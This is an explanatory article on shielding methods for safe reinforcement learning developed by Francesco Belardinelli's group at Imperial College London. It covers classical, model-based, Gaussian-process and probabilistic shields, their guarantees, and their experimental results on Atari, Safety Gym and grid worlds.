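# Francesco Belardinelli's work on safe reinforcement learning and shielding at Imperial College London

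## Shielding, and Belardinelli's group at Imperial

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Some of the errors it makes while learning are dangerous. Francesco Belardinelli, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, leads a research group that works on this problem. The group's main tool is the shield, a component that checks the agent's actions and blocks or replaces those that would break a safety condition.

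Subtracting reward whenever the agent does something unsafe is a simpler remedy, and it helps, but it doesn't guarantee safety. An agent learns from a penalty only after incurring one, so the first crashes still happen. Even after training, an agent acting on its best current knowledge may choose an unsafe action, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*. Raising the penalty can also impair learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) penalized a simulated robot heavily for unsafe moves, and it never reached the score of a robot without the heavy penalty.

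### How a shield works

Any guarantee needs a model of the environment and a precise statement of the rule. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward function and, for each state and action, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. The agent's policy determines how it chooses an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

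For the rule, researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate it with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. A heater keeps the water warm at an energy cost that depends on the water level in some unknown way, and the agent's task is to learn to run the tank cheaply. It must also never let the tank run dry or overflow, and whenever it switches the valve it must leave the new setting in place for at least three seconds, to limit wear. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", the rules include:

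- G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The second line requires that if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A matching formula covers opening. These are all safety rules in the technical sense, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it.

A computer can translate such a rule into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks the history and signals when the agent has broken the rule. For the valve, the automaton needs six states to record whether the valve is open or closed and for how long, up to three seconds, plus an error state for switching too early. The automaton is useful because whether the agent may close the valve depends on how long the valve has been open, which the automaton's state records but the water level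 alone does not reveal.

Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield from this automaton and a coarse model of the environment before training starts. The model of the tank divides the water level into a hundred one-litre bands and records which band can follow which. It contains no probabilities and can be rough as long as it includes everything the real tank can do.

The algorithm then combines the automaton and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. The game for the tank has 602 states: 600 combinations of six automaton states and a hundred bands, one state for failure, and one for any behaviour the model rules out. At each turn the environment picks the next observation and the agent picks an action. The agent wins if it never reaches failure, whatever the environment does.

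The algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the failure state, which it marks as dangerous. It then marks every state in which, whatever action the agent takes, some response from the environment leads to a dangerous state. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield blocks every action that could take the agent out of it.

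In the tank, this produces limits that the rules don't state. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres while nothing flowed out. When the valve is open and the tank holds between three and four litres, the shield forbids closing the valve, because the tank could lose a litre in each of the next three seconds. The level might hold steady, but the worst case is possible in the model, so the shield has to allow for it.

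A finished shield can act before the agent, by giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second arrangement works even with a policy that has already finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, it requires a rule for scoring an action that the agent chose but never carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. With either method, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

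### What the shield promises and what it costs

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that if the environment behaves as the model allows, the agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, and always has at least one action available. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, taking it would leave a non-zero chance of a violation no matter what the agent did next. A more lenient shield would therefore lose the guarantee. They also show that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges with a shield, provided that the agent can observe the shield's state where this matters and that the shield's corrections follow a fixed rule.

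Their experiments covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the tank and the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The computing times they report are all two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest the shield prevented violations and left the score about the same. In the larger grid world, only one of four shielded agents found the best path. That agent submitted three actions in order of preference and received no penalty for rejected ones. So a shield can speed up learning, but how it corrects the agent matters a good deal.

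In both grid worlds, the researchers also supplied an exact model of the environment. The method requires someone to know the safety dynamics, the part of the environment's transition probabilities that matters for the safety rule. Building a classical shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable, because without this knowledge no one can tell which actions are safe in which states. The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. In the game, any behaviour that the model rules out counts as a win for the agent, so the shield does not protect against it. For example, if the real tank sprang a leak that the model had ruled out, the proof would no longer apply.

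Preparing for everything the environment might do can also make an agent too cautious. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a simulation of a delivery drone flying among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind pushes it off course. A shield that tolerated no risk of a collision within twenty steps made the drone fly the long way round, which reduced its reward. When the shield tolerated a 3% or 5% risk, the drone could fly between the buildings. It learned faster and earned more reward than either the zero-risk drone or an unshielded one, but it had more violations than the zero-risk drone.

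Much other research on safe reinforcement learning uses constrained methods, such as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which give the agent a safety cost alongside its reward and train a policy to keep the expected cost below a limit. These methods have the advantage of not requiring a model of the safety dynamics, but they limit only the average cost, so a policy can meet the limit and still cause violations. If each violation adds 1 to the cost and the limit is 0.1 per run, a policy that causes one violation in every ten runs meets the limit, as does one that causes ten violations in one run out of every hundred. Neither policy satisfies "never overflow", and a classical shield rules out both if its model is correct.

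### Belardinelli and the Formal Methods in AI group

Shielding originated outside Imperial. Alshiekh and colleagues, who worked in Austin, Graz and Bremen, took the basic idea from earlier work on shields for conventional reactive systems. Belardinelli came to the subject from logic. His curriculum vitae, *Dr Francesco Belardinelli*, records degrees in philosophy from Pisa and a 2006 doctorate in logic from the Scuola Normale Superiore there. His dissertation was on quantified modal logic and the ontology of physical objects. He first worked at Imperial from 2009 to 2012, initially as a Marie Curie fellow, and then held a permanent post at the Université d'Evry in France. He returned to Imperial as a lecturer in October 2018 and has been a senior lecturer since September 2021.

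For most of that time he worked on verifying multi-agent systems. A typical problem is to decide whether a group of agents, each with only partial information, has a strategy that forces a given outcome. Constructing a classical shield involves a similar problem, with a single agent playing against its environment, so the move to shielding was perhaps smaller than it looks. He began publishing on reinforcement learning in 2020, and his first paper with shielding in its title, written with Peter He and Borja León, followed in 2022.

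His group, Formal Methods in AI (FMAI), lists four doctoral students among its current members. Alex Goodall works on shielding and learned models of the environment, Omar Adalat on safe learning with several agents, Maksim Anisimov on agents that must keep old skills while learning new ones, and Titus Buckworth on methods that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The group also includes a research fellow, Farbod Faraji, who applies such methods to fusion plasma, and a master's student, Ashutosh Agrahari, with a project in safe reinforcement learning. Edwin Hamel-de le Court, until recently the group's postdoctoral researcher, now appears as a visitor. He and Goodall are the first authors of most of the group's shielding papers. The group also works on topics other than shielding. For example, Francis Rhys Ward, who graduated in 2025, wrote his thesis on deception in AI agents.

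Much of the shielding work tries to relax the requirements of the classical method. Hamel-de le Court, Belardinelli and their co-authors write in the abstract of *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which FMAI lists among its publications, that knowledge of the safety dynamics is a requirement "seldom met in practice". One response is to learn a model and check actions against it, as Goodall and Belardinelli do in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024). *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Hamel-de le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, still assumes known safety dynamics but limits risk instead of banning it entirely. The group has put its algorithms into a software library called MASA.

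Hamel-de le Court's post was funded by a two-year grant (2023 to 2025) from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. Imperial College London's *An Abstraction-based Technique for Safe Reinforcement Learning (EPSRC NIA Project)* describes two gaps that the project aimed to fill. Researchers understood systems with several learning agents less well than single agents, and most verification methods failed as the number of states grew. The project proposed to address both through abstraction, which replaces the full environment with a smaller model that preserves every feature relevant to safety. The water-tank model, with its hundred bands, is a simple example of abstraction.

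Belardinelli is also deputy director of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which King's College London and Imperial run together with funding from UK Research and Innovation. He became a co-director, in charge of training, in October 2019 and deputy director in October 2024. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge the centre's funding in their 2024 paper.

### The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab

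Alessio Lomuscio, Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence, leads the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL), also in Imperial's Department of Computing, which works on a similar subject but is separate from Belardinelli's group. SAIL developed Venus and VeriNet, which verify neural networks, and MCMAS, which checks models of multi-agent systems against rules about what happens, what the agents know and what they can bring about. Verifying a network means proving that it has some property, for instance that small changes to an image never alter its classification. A shield doesn't require such a proof about the agent's network because it controls the agent's actions.

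The two groups do have close ties. Both recruit students through the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, whose *People* page lists Lomuscio as its founding deputy director, the role Belardinelli now holds. From December 2015 to August 2016, Belardinelli was a research associate on Lomuscio's EPSRC fellowship, "Trusted Autonomous Systems". Belardinelli's curriculum vitae lists a hundred refereed papers up to 2024, 35 of them co-written with Lomuscio. Those 35 papers, dated between 2007 and 2022, are about logic and the verification of multi-agent systems, and none is about shielding. SAIL's *Publications* page lists no joint paper with Belardinelli from 2023 onwards.

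## Checking actions against a learned model of the environment

A classical shield requires a model of the environment, which is manageable to write for a water tank but much harder for a video game or a robot with a camera. One alternative is to look ahead in a simulator. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues ran the game's own program forward to see where an action could lead before the agent took it. According to Goodall and Belardinelli's *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), this shield looked five steps ahead and reduced several kinds of violation that follow soon after a mistake. However, it needs the simulator every time the agent acts, and in the worst case it must try every possible path.

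Belardinelli's group took from this work a set of expert safety labels for Atari games, which mark when an agent breaks a rule. The group also took the concept of bounded safety, the condition that no violation occurs within a fixed number of future steps.

The group's own approach is to learn the simulator as a world model, a neural network trained on experience to predict how the environment will respond to actions. The model compresses what the agent observes into a set of numbers called the latent state, then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action. It can therefore simulate many possible futures with little computation and without acting in the real environment.

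He, León and Belardinelli (2021) introduced this idea as latent shielding in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, which appeared in workshop proceedings in 2022. They extended the world model with a component that classifies each latent state as safe or unsafe. Before the agent acts, the shield simulates several futures that begin with the proposed action. If too many contain an unsafe state, the shield checks other actions until it finds one that looks safe. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

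If an untrained model classifies every state as unsafe, the shield stops the agent from exploring, and the model never gets the data that would correct it. Belardinelli and his colleagues therefore left the shield off at first and turned it on once the model's error in predicting violations had levelled out. They acknowledge that their method loses the formal guarantees of classical shielding.

Latent shielding looks 15 steps ahead, which Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) considered short-sighted in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Simulating further doesn't help much, because small prediction errors accumulate from step to step. The paper's method, approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), extends the look-ahead without simulating more steps and adds a theory of how reliable the check is.

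### How AMBS decides

AMBS doesn't require prior knowledge of the safety dynamics, but it does require each state to be labeled with the basic facts that hold in it. At every step the agent receives these labels along with an image and a reward. A formula over the labels defines safety. In the submarine game Seaquest, the formula is (surface ⇒ diver) ∧ ¬hit ∧ ¬out-of-oxygen, which means the submarine may surface only with a diver aboard and must never be hit or run out of oxygen. So someone must be able to recognize a violation when it happens, which is a much weaker requirement than knowing in advance what leads to one.

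The world model is DreamerV3, an existing system that learns to predict images, rewards and the end of an episode. Goodall and Belardinelli added a predictor of safety costs, where a safe state costs 0 and a violation costs 10. The agent then trains three further components on futures simulated in the world model:

- The task policy learns to collect reward.
- The backup policy ignores reward and learns only to keep the cost low.
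- Two safety critics estimate the future cost of violations from a given state if the task policy stays in control. The shield uses the lower of their two estimates, because overestimates would make it too cautious.

The critics provide the longer look-ahead. The shield simulates 15 steps, and the critics' estimate at the last one stands in for what happens afterwards, which extends the horizon to 30. Each time the task policy proposes an action, the shield works as follows:

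1. It simulates 512 futures. Each begins with the proposed action and continues with the task policy. They differ because both the model's predictions and the policy's choices involve chance.
2. For each future it adds up the predicted costs, discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step, and adds the critics' estimate for the final state.
3. It counts the future as safe if the total is below 10 × 0.997²⁹, or about 9.2. A violation at step 30 would cost that much, and an earlier one would cost more.
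4. If the share of safe futures is high enough, the agent carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

The look-ahead is weaker in its second half, beyond the simulated steps, where it mainly catches violations that are close to certain. A critic estimates an average cost, so a state from which half of all continuations end in a violation has a value of around 5. That is well below the threshold of 9.2, so a future that reaches such a state at step 15 still counts as safe.

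### What the theorems guarantee

The property that AMBS checks is a probabilistic version of bounded safety. A state satisfies it if

P(no violation in the next n steps) ≥ 1 − Δ,

where Δ is the risk that the user tolerates. The shield can only estimate this probability from a sample, so Goodall and Belardinelli ask how many futures it takes to get within ε of the true value, except with a small probability δ. If the samples came from the true dynamics, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, would give

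m ≥ (1/2ε²) log(2/δ).

A learned model adds a second source of error. The proof allots half of ε to the model and half to sampling, and putting ε/2 in place of ε in the first formula gives

m ≥ (2/ε²) log(2/δ).

This second bound requires that, from every state, the model's probabilities for the next state be within ε/n of the true ones in total variation distance. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same set of outcomes.

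The experiments used Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.09, m = 512 and a horizon of 30 steps. To allow for estimation error, the shield requires a safe share of at least 1 − Δ + ε = 0.99, so at least 507 of the 512 futures must be safe, which makes the 10% tolerance a rather strict test in practice. The condition on the model allows an error of 0.09/30 = 0.003 per step.

With true dynamics, 512 samples limit the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε to about 0.05%. With a learned model, the same number of samples limits it to only about 25%. An appendix to the paper lists 1%, citing a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety. Ignoring underestimates halves the 25% to about 13%, and reaching 1% by this formula would take over 1,100 samples. These figures are upper limits, so the actual chance of error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

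### Results on Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games, using the same settings and 10 million interactions for each. They compared it with plain DreamerV3 and with LAG, a constrained version of DreamerV3 that adjusts a penalty on safety costs during training. The table gives total violations during training and the best single-episode score.

| Game | Violations: DreamerV3 | Violations: AMBS | Violations: LAG | Best score: DreamerV3 | Best score: AMBS | Best score: LAG |
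|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 14,738 | 44,467 | 19,832 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 2,369 | 2,367 | 2,365 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 97,000 | 117,200 | 97,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 4,860 | 145,550 | 1,940 |

AMBS had the fewest violations of the three in every game, but the size of the improvement varied widely. Violations fell by 97% in KungFuMaster but by only 21% in Enduro, a driving game in which the agent must not crash. Two older algorithms, Rainbow with 108,000 violations and IQN with 129,012, did better in Enduro, although they use neither a world model nor any safety information. The researchers could not explain this but suggested that DreamerV3 may suit the game less well.

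The shield did not lower the agent's score, and in Assault and Seaquest the best score rose steeply. Goodall and Belardinelli's explanation is that avoiding violations probably also helps the agent score in these games. In Seaquest, for example, the agent can play for longer if it keeps its submarine supplied with oxygen. They note that avoiding violations won't always help the agent score.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. Each agent had only one training run per game, so the differences between agents could partly be luck, and an agent's best episode overstates how well its policy usually performs. The LAG agent also used default settings from a different benchmark, so its poor results may partly reflect a lack of tuning. Even so, a drop from 427,476 violations to 10,936 is hard to attribute to chance alone.

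### Where the protection is weak

AMBS offers little protection early in training, when every component is still unreliable. The cost predictor learns to recognise violations from labelled experience, so the agent normally has to commit some first. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting from existing or expert data, which would help where such data exist.

The backup policy is also a weak point because its actions, unlike the replacement actions of a classical shield, are not proven safe. It is another neural network trained in the same imperfect world model, and the shield carries out its actions without testing them. An engineer who already has a reliable fallback, such as braking in a car, can use that instead.

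The condition on model error is the hardest to check, because in a large environment that would require knowing the true dynamics. For small environments, the paper proves how much data is enough. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.003 with 99% confidence would by that formula take about 14 million trials of each action in each state, more than an entire Atari run. Less data might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. For environments with images, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the model's error on true states is no larger than its error on latent states, provided that the latent state captures everything relevant in the agent's history. DreamerV3's training reduces the error on latent states, which is a reason to expect a good model but doesn't show that the error is below 0.003.

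The test's guarantee covers only the next 30 steps, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher. If an agent had exactly the permitted 10% risk in each successive stretch of 30 steps, its chance of avoiding any violation over 1,000 steps would be about 3%. The strict threshold of 507 safe futures should keep the real risk lower than in this example.

### Continuous control and penalties

In Atari games, safety and score mostly went together. The follow-up paper, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, tested AMBS in Safety Gym, where the two conflict. Simulated robots in Safety Gym earn reward by reaching a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas. The agent sees 64 × 64 pixel images and controls its motors with continuous values.

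Plain AMBS gave erratic results there. Goodall and Belardinelli suspected that the two policies were competing for control. When the shortest way to a goal crosses a hazard, the task policy keeps heading into it and the backup policy keeps stopping the robot, so the robot makes no progress. The task policy trains on reward alone and has no reason to look for a way round. The remedy was to give it safety information during training, in one of three ways:

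- The penalty critic (PENL) subtracts the expected future safety cost from the expected reward.
- PLPG, adapted from earlier work on probabilistic logic, also reduces the weight of the reward from an action if the action lowers the backup policy's chance of staying safe.
- COPT looks for counter-examples, meaning simulated futures that contain a violation, and reduces the weight of the reward earned in them. It keeps the penalty as well.

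The researchers ran each version with five random seeds. Each run lasted 1 million frames in two environments and 1.5 million in the harder PointGoal2, which has fragile vases and more obstacles. The baseline was again DreamerV3 with LAG.

| Environment | Measure | AMBS + PENL | AMBS + PLPG | AMBS + COPT | LAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Violations | 9,354 | 13,937 | 10,766 | 24,996 |
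| PointGoal1 | Return | 17.32 | 17.76 | 18.19 | 19.15 |
| PointGoal2 | Violations | 29,720 | 30,673 | 30,839 | 52,157 |
| PointGoal2 | Return | 10.64 | 10.30 | 9.16 | 15.78 |
| CarGoal1 | Violations | 11,423 | 13,236 | 14,500 | 28,639 |
| CarGoal1 | Return | 8.87 | 5.86 | 5.96 | 11.23 |

The shielded agents had between 41% and 63% fewer violations than the baseline. This is better evidence than the Atari test because it comes from several runs on a benchmark commonly used for constrained methods. However, returns were 5% to 10% lower in PointGoal1 and 21% to 48% lower in the other two environments, a drop that was not visible in the Atari games. The researchers expect the gap to close with longer training, and in a 10-million-frame run on PointGoal1, PLPG reached a return of 19.45 against 19.74 for LAG. The simple penalty critic, which had the fewest violations in the shorter runs, became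 unstable in the long one and finished at 16.60. The researchers did no long runs in the two environments with the larger gaps.

The paper also extends the sample bound to continuous states, with a stricter condition on the model that amounts to an error of at most ε/2n per step, or 0.0015 with the same settings. The stricter figure seems the right one to use, because an error of 0.003 in each of 30 steps can add up to nearly 0.09, the whole of ε, leaving almost nothing for sampling error. Checking the condition remains a problem, and the researchers say it may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently.

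### A shield that calculates its uncertainty

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), which Goodall wrote with Belardinelli, the shield also learns the dynamics, but with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. The margin is wide where data are scarce and narrows as they accumulate. But the user must supply a trusted linear backup controller and a region of safe states that the system never leaves once this controller takes over inside it, neither of which AMBS needs. The method works on short lists of measurements, such as positions and speeds, and not on images.

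AMBS estimates what will happen if the task policy stays in control, whereas the Gaussian-process shield checks whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. The shield calculates how the uncertainty spreads over the next N steps under that controller, which gives an ellipsoid of likely states for each step. If every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the known safe region, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

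This design gives a safety guarantee for the whole run. The system starts inside the safe region, and the shield accepts only actions that leave the backup controller a checked route back to safety. This check can fail with a small probability at each step, and the total risk is at most the sum of those probabilities. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90%.

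The method avoids sampling because these tolerances are so small. By a formula Goodall quotes from earlier work, certifying a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 simulated futures for every action. Calculating the ellipsoids directly takes no more computation as the tolerance shrinks. The backup controller has to be linear so that this calculation can track the uncertainty through it exactly.

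The guarantee requires smooth dynamics, correct margins of error from the Gaussian processes, and predicted states that roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Goodall tested the last condition with 5,000 samples per step. It held for most steps in the pole-balancing task, but in the first obstacle-avoidance task the samples failed the test at 13 of 21 steps. A test with that many samples detects even small deviations, and approximations in the sampling may have contributed to the failures, so the effect on safety could be minor.

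The experiments ran five seeds on each of ten tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill and steering around obstacles. At the end of training, the shielded agent had an empirical safety probability of 1.000 in all ten. CPO reached 1.000 in two tasks and PPO-Lagrangian in one, though neither had a backup controller. Two earlier shields, MPS and DMPS, were also perfectly safe, but they received the exact dynamics and ran without noise. Of the three shields, the new one had the highest return, or tied for it, in seven tasks.

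Safety meant much lower reward in some tasks. In a version of the pole task that rewards moving the cart at a set speed, the shielded agent received a reward of 30.7, compared with 152 for CPO, which was safe 98% of the time. Violations also occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data, so this method does not prevent the first mistakes either.

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, was the largest system. The shielded agent stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and earned 1,000 points, but the shield intervened at every step, so the linear controller kept the robot standing and the learned policy never acted. Goodall attributes this to the difficulty of finding a good backup controller and verifying a large enough safe region for such a system, and adds that Gaussian processes become computationally demanding beyond about 20 state variables.

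## Enforcing temporal-logic rules with a limit on total risk

AMBS limits the risk only over the next 30 steps. In three other papers, Belardinelli and his co-authors limit the total risk of a whole run instead. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

P(the agent ever breaks the rule) ≤ p,

where the user chooses p. The limit applies to each run, so with p = 0.01 a thousand training runs could still include about ten violations. The methods differ mainly in how much someone must know about the environment beforehand.

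### From histories to states

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) test the rule that the submarine in Seaquest must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The rule is written G(diver → F≤30 surface), where F≤30 means "at some point in the next 30 steps". It depends on history because a single screen may show a diver aboard but not how long ago the submarine picked the diver up.

As in the water-tank shield, the solution is to pair each state of the environment with a state of the safety automaton, which here acts as a countdown. Goodall and Belardinelli give this automaton 31 states in one place and 32 in another, probably because the lower count leaves out the error state. The rule needs one state for "no deadline running", thirty for the steps left and one for a missed deadline, which is the error state. Breaking the rule then means reaching a pair that contains the error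 state, so a rule about history becomes a set of states to avoid.

Pairing multiplies the number of states, so a 225-cell grid world and a 22-state automaton produce 4,950 pairs. However, the automaton's transitions are known and deterministic, so a method that learns the dynamics has to estimate only the original environment's transitions.

### Known dynamics and the risk budget

The method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires the exact probabilities of the safety dynamics. From these it computes the least avoidable risk β(s) of each state, which is the chance of an eventual violation if the agent does everything it can to prevent one. For an unsafe state β is 1, and for any other state

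β(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Repeatedly applying this equation from zero approaches β from below, so stopping early would understate the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall therefore use interval iteration, an algorithm that also supplies an upper bound, and build the shield from that bound.

The agent starts with a risk budget of p, the probability of a violation that is still permitted over the rest of the run. At each step it chooses an action and also decides what budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield imposes two conditions:

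- The budget for each next state must be at least that state's least avoidable risk.
- The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed the current budget.

Suppose an action leads with probability 0.1 to a state whose unavoidable risk is 0.3, and otherwise to safety. The action uses at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 of the budget. An agent with a budget of 0.05 may take it and assign the remaining 0.02 to the safe branch. That branch has probability 0.9, so its budget is 0.02/0.9, or about 0.022. An agent with a budget of 0.02 can't take the action every time, but it may choose it with probability up to ⅔ and a riskless action otherwise, because ⅔ × 0.03 = 0.02.

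The conditions keep the total risk at or below p because the average budget never rises. An agent can enter an unsafe state only with a budget of 1, so if the average budget is at most p, the probability of doing so is at most p. The safety theorem covers every policy that chooses actions from the current state and budget, however badly trained, so the limit holds from the first training run.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall also prove that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield is the best of all safe policies. If the shield uses an upper bound on β instead, the return approaches that optimum as the bound tightens, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. The budget is useful here too, because the best safe policy may have to depend on the past. This can happen because the return discounts later rewards, while the safety limit gives late and early violations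 equal weight.

The researchers trained PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with the shield and compared it with unshielded PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The tests included four grid worlds, a data buffer for streaming media, and a version of Pacman with one ghost and a coin in every position. For Pacman, the shield used an abstraction that ignored the coins but still had over 100,000 states. The risk limits ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the shielded agent stayed within them throughout training in every environment. It reached or nearly reached the maximum reward in the grid worlds. In the two with lava to get past, it learned much more slowly than unshielded PPO, which went straight for the goal despite the danger. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO learned to stay within the limits but earned considerably less reward.

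Requiring the agent to divide the budget in advance complicates learning, but it gives the shield information about the agent's policy that it would otherwise lack. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a shield based only on the history and the agent's current choice can't, in general, both guarantee a risk limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, the agent reaches one of two states, each with probability 0.5, and each state offers a safe action and a fatal one. The risk limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state is within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent proposes the fatal action, such a shield can't distinguish between these policies, because they differ only in what the agent would have done in the state it didn't reach. If the agent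 must divide the budget before chance determines the state, it can assign 1 to one state and 0 to the other, but it can't assign 1 to both.

Heck and colleagues also criticize the δ-shield, a common earlier type that allows any action whose risk is within a fixed factor of the lowest achievable risk. In another of their examples, the safest route has a 10% risk, and each of two optional detours would raise the risk to 19% if the agent took the safest route afterwards. A δ-shield that tolerates twice the minimum risk allows both detours, but taking both raises the total risk to 27.1%. The shield can't prevent this because it doesn't carry a risk budget from one step to the next.

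### Learning the probabilities from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known probabilities with estimates from data. Belardinelli is a co-author, along with researchers from Manchester, Aachen and Oxford. The method samples each action in each state many times and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of each transition. These intervals define a set of possible models, and the shield requires the same budget rule to hold for every model in the set.

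In the earlier example, suppose the samples show only that the chance of reaching the risky state is between 0.05 and 0.2. In the worst case, the action carries a risk of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so an agent with a budget of 0.05 can no longer take it every time, even though the true risk is 0.03.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit for every model in the set. The guarantee therefore holds in the real environment if the true probabilities all lie inside their intervals, which had a probability of at least 95% in the experiments. They also prove that the loss of reward relative to the best safe policy shrinks as the intervals narrow. When the shield uses an abstraction, this second result requires the abstract history to determine the full one, much as the record of Pacman's moves determines which coins are left.

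The method needs either a list of the possible transitions or a known minimum probability for any transition that exists, because samples alone can't rule out an unseen transition. With a known minimum, enough samples make it very unlikely that a transition has been missed.

In the experiments, the researchers also built shields without intervals. They applied the 2025 method to point estimates, which take the observed frequency of each transition as its probability. These shields often earned good rewards, but they frequently broke the risk limit when samples were small or moderate. For example, a transition with a true probability of 10% has about a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples, and a shield built on the point estimate would then treat it as impossible. A 95% confidence interval for that one transition would still extend to about 31%.

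The robust shields met the limit in every environment where the researchers could build them. Each measurement used 15 episodes, so a single violation changed it by nearly seven percentage points. Averaging over training and three random seeds reduced this noise.

With few samples, the robust shields were safer than necessary and earned less reward. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the risk limit. With up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state, rewards came close to those of a shield that used the exact probabilities.

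Collecting such data requires a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) object to collecting data before shielding the agent, because nothing keeps it safe during collection. The objection is weaker if the data come from a simulator, where a crash harms no one, but then the guarantee holds only if the simulator's probabilities match those of the real environment.

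Brorholt and colleagues instead update the shield while the agent learns. They assume the possible transitions are known, but they don't assume a simulator that can start from any state. As with latent shielding, an overly cautious early shield may stop the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. They consider one remedy, an optimistic shield, which uses the lower end of each risk estimate. If an action's risk is estimated at 10% to 30% and the tolerance is 20%, the optimistic shield allows the action and a robust one blocks it. Their shields ignore risk from earlier steps, so they don't enforce a limit on total risk.

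### RECREG and limits for each step

RECREG, short for recovery-based shielding for regular safety properties, has a simpler design. As in AMBS, a task policy pursues reward and a backup policy learns only to avoid violations. The shield checks whether the chance of ever breaking the rule would be below pₜ, the limit for the current step, if the agent took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy for the rest of the run. If so, the agent may take the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses. The agent doesn't have to divide a budget, because the designer fixes the step limits so that they sum to at most p.

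The designer can split p equally over a run of known length. For endless runs, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest pₜ = 6p/(π²(t + 1)²), which sums to p. Either choice can block actions that a budget would permit. The action in the earlier example uses 0.03 of the budget, with p = 0.05. With equal limits over 40 steps, each limit is 0.00125, so the shield always blocks the action. With the decreasing limits, the first is about 0.0304 and the second 0.0076, so the agent could take the action only as its first move.

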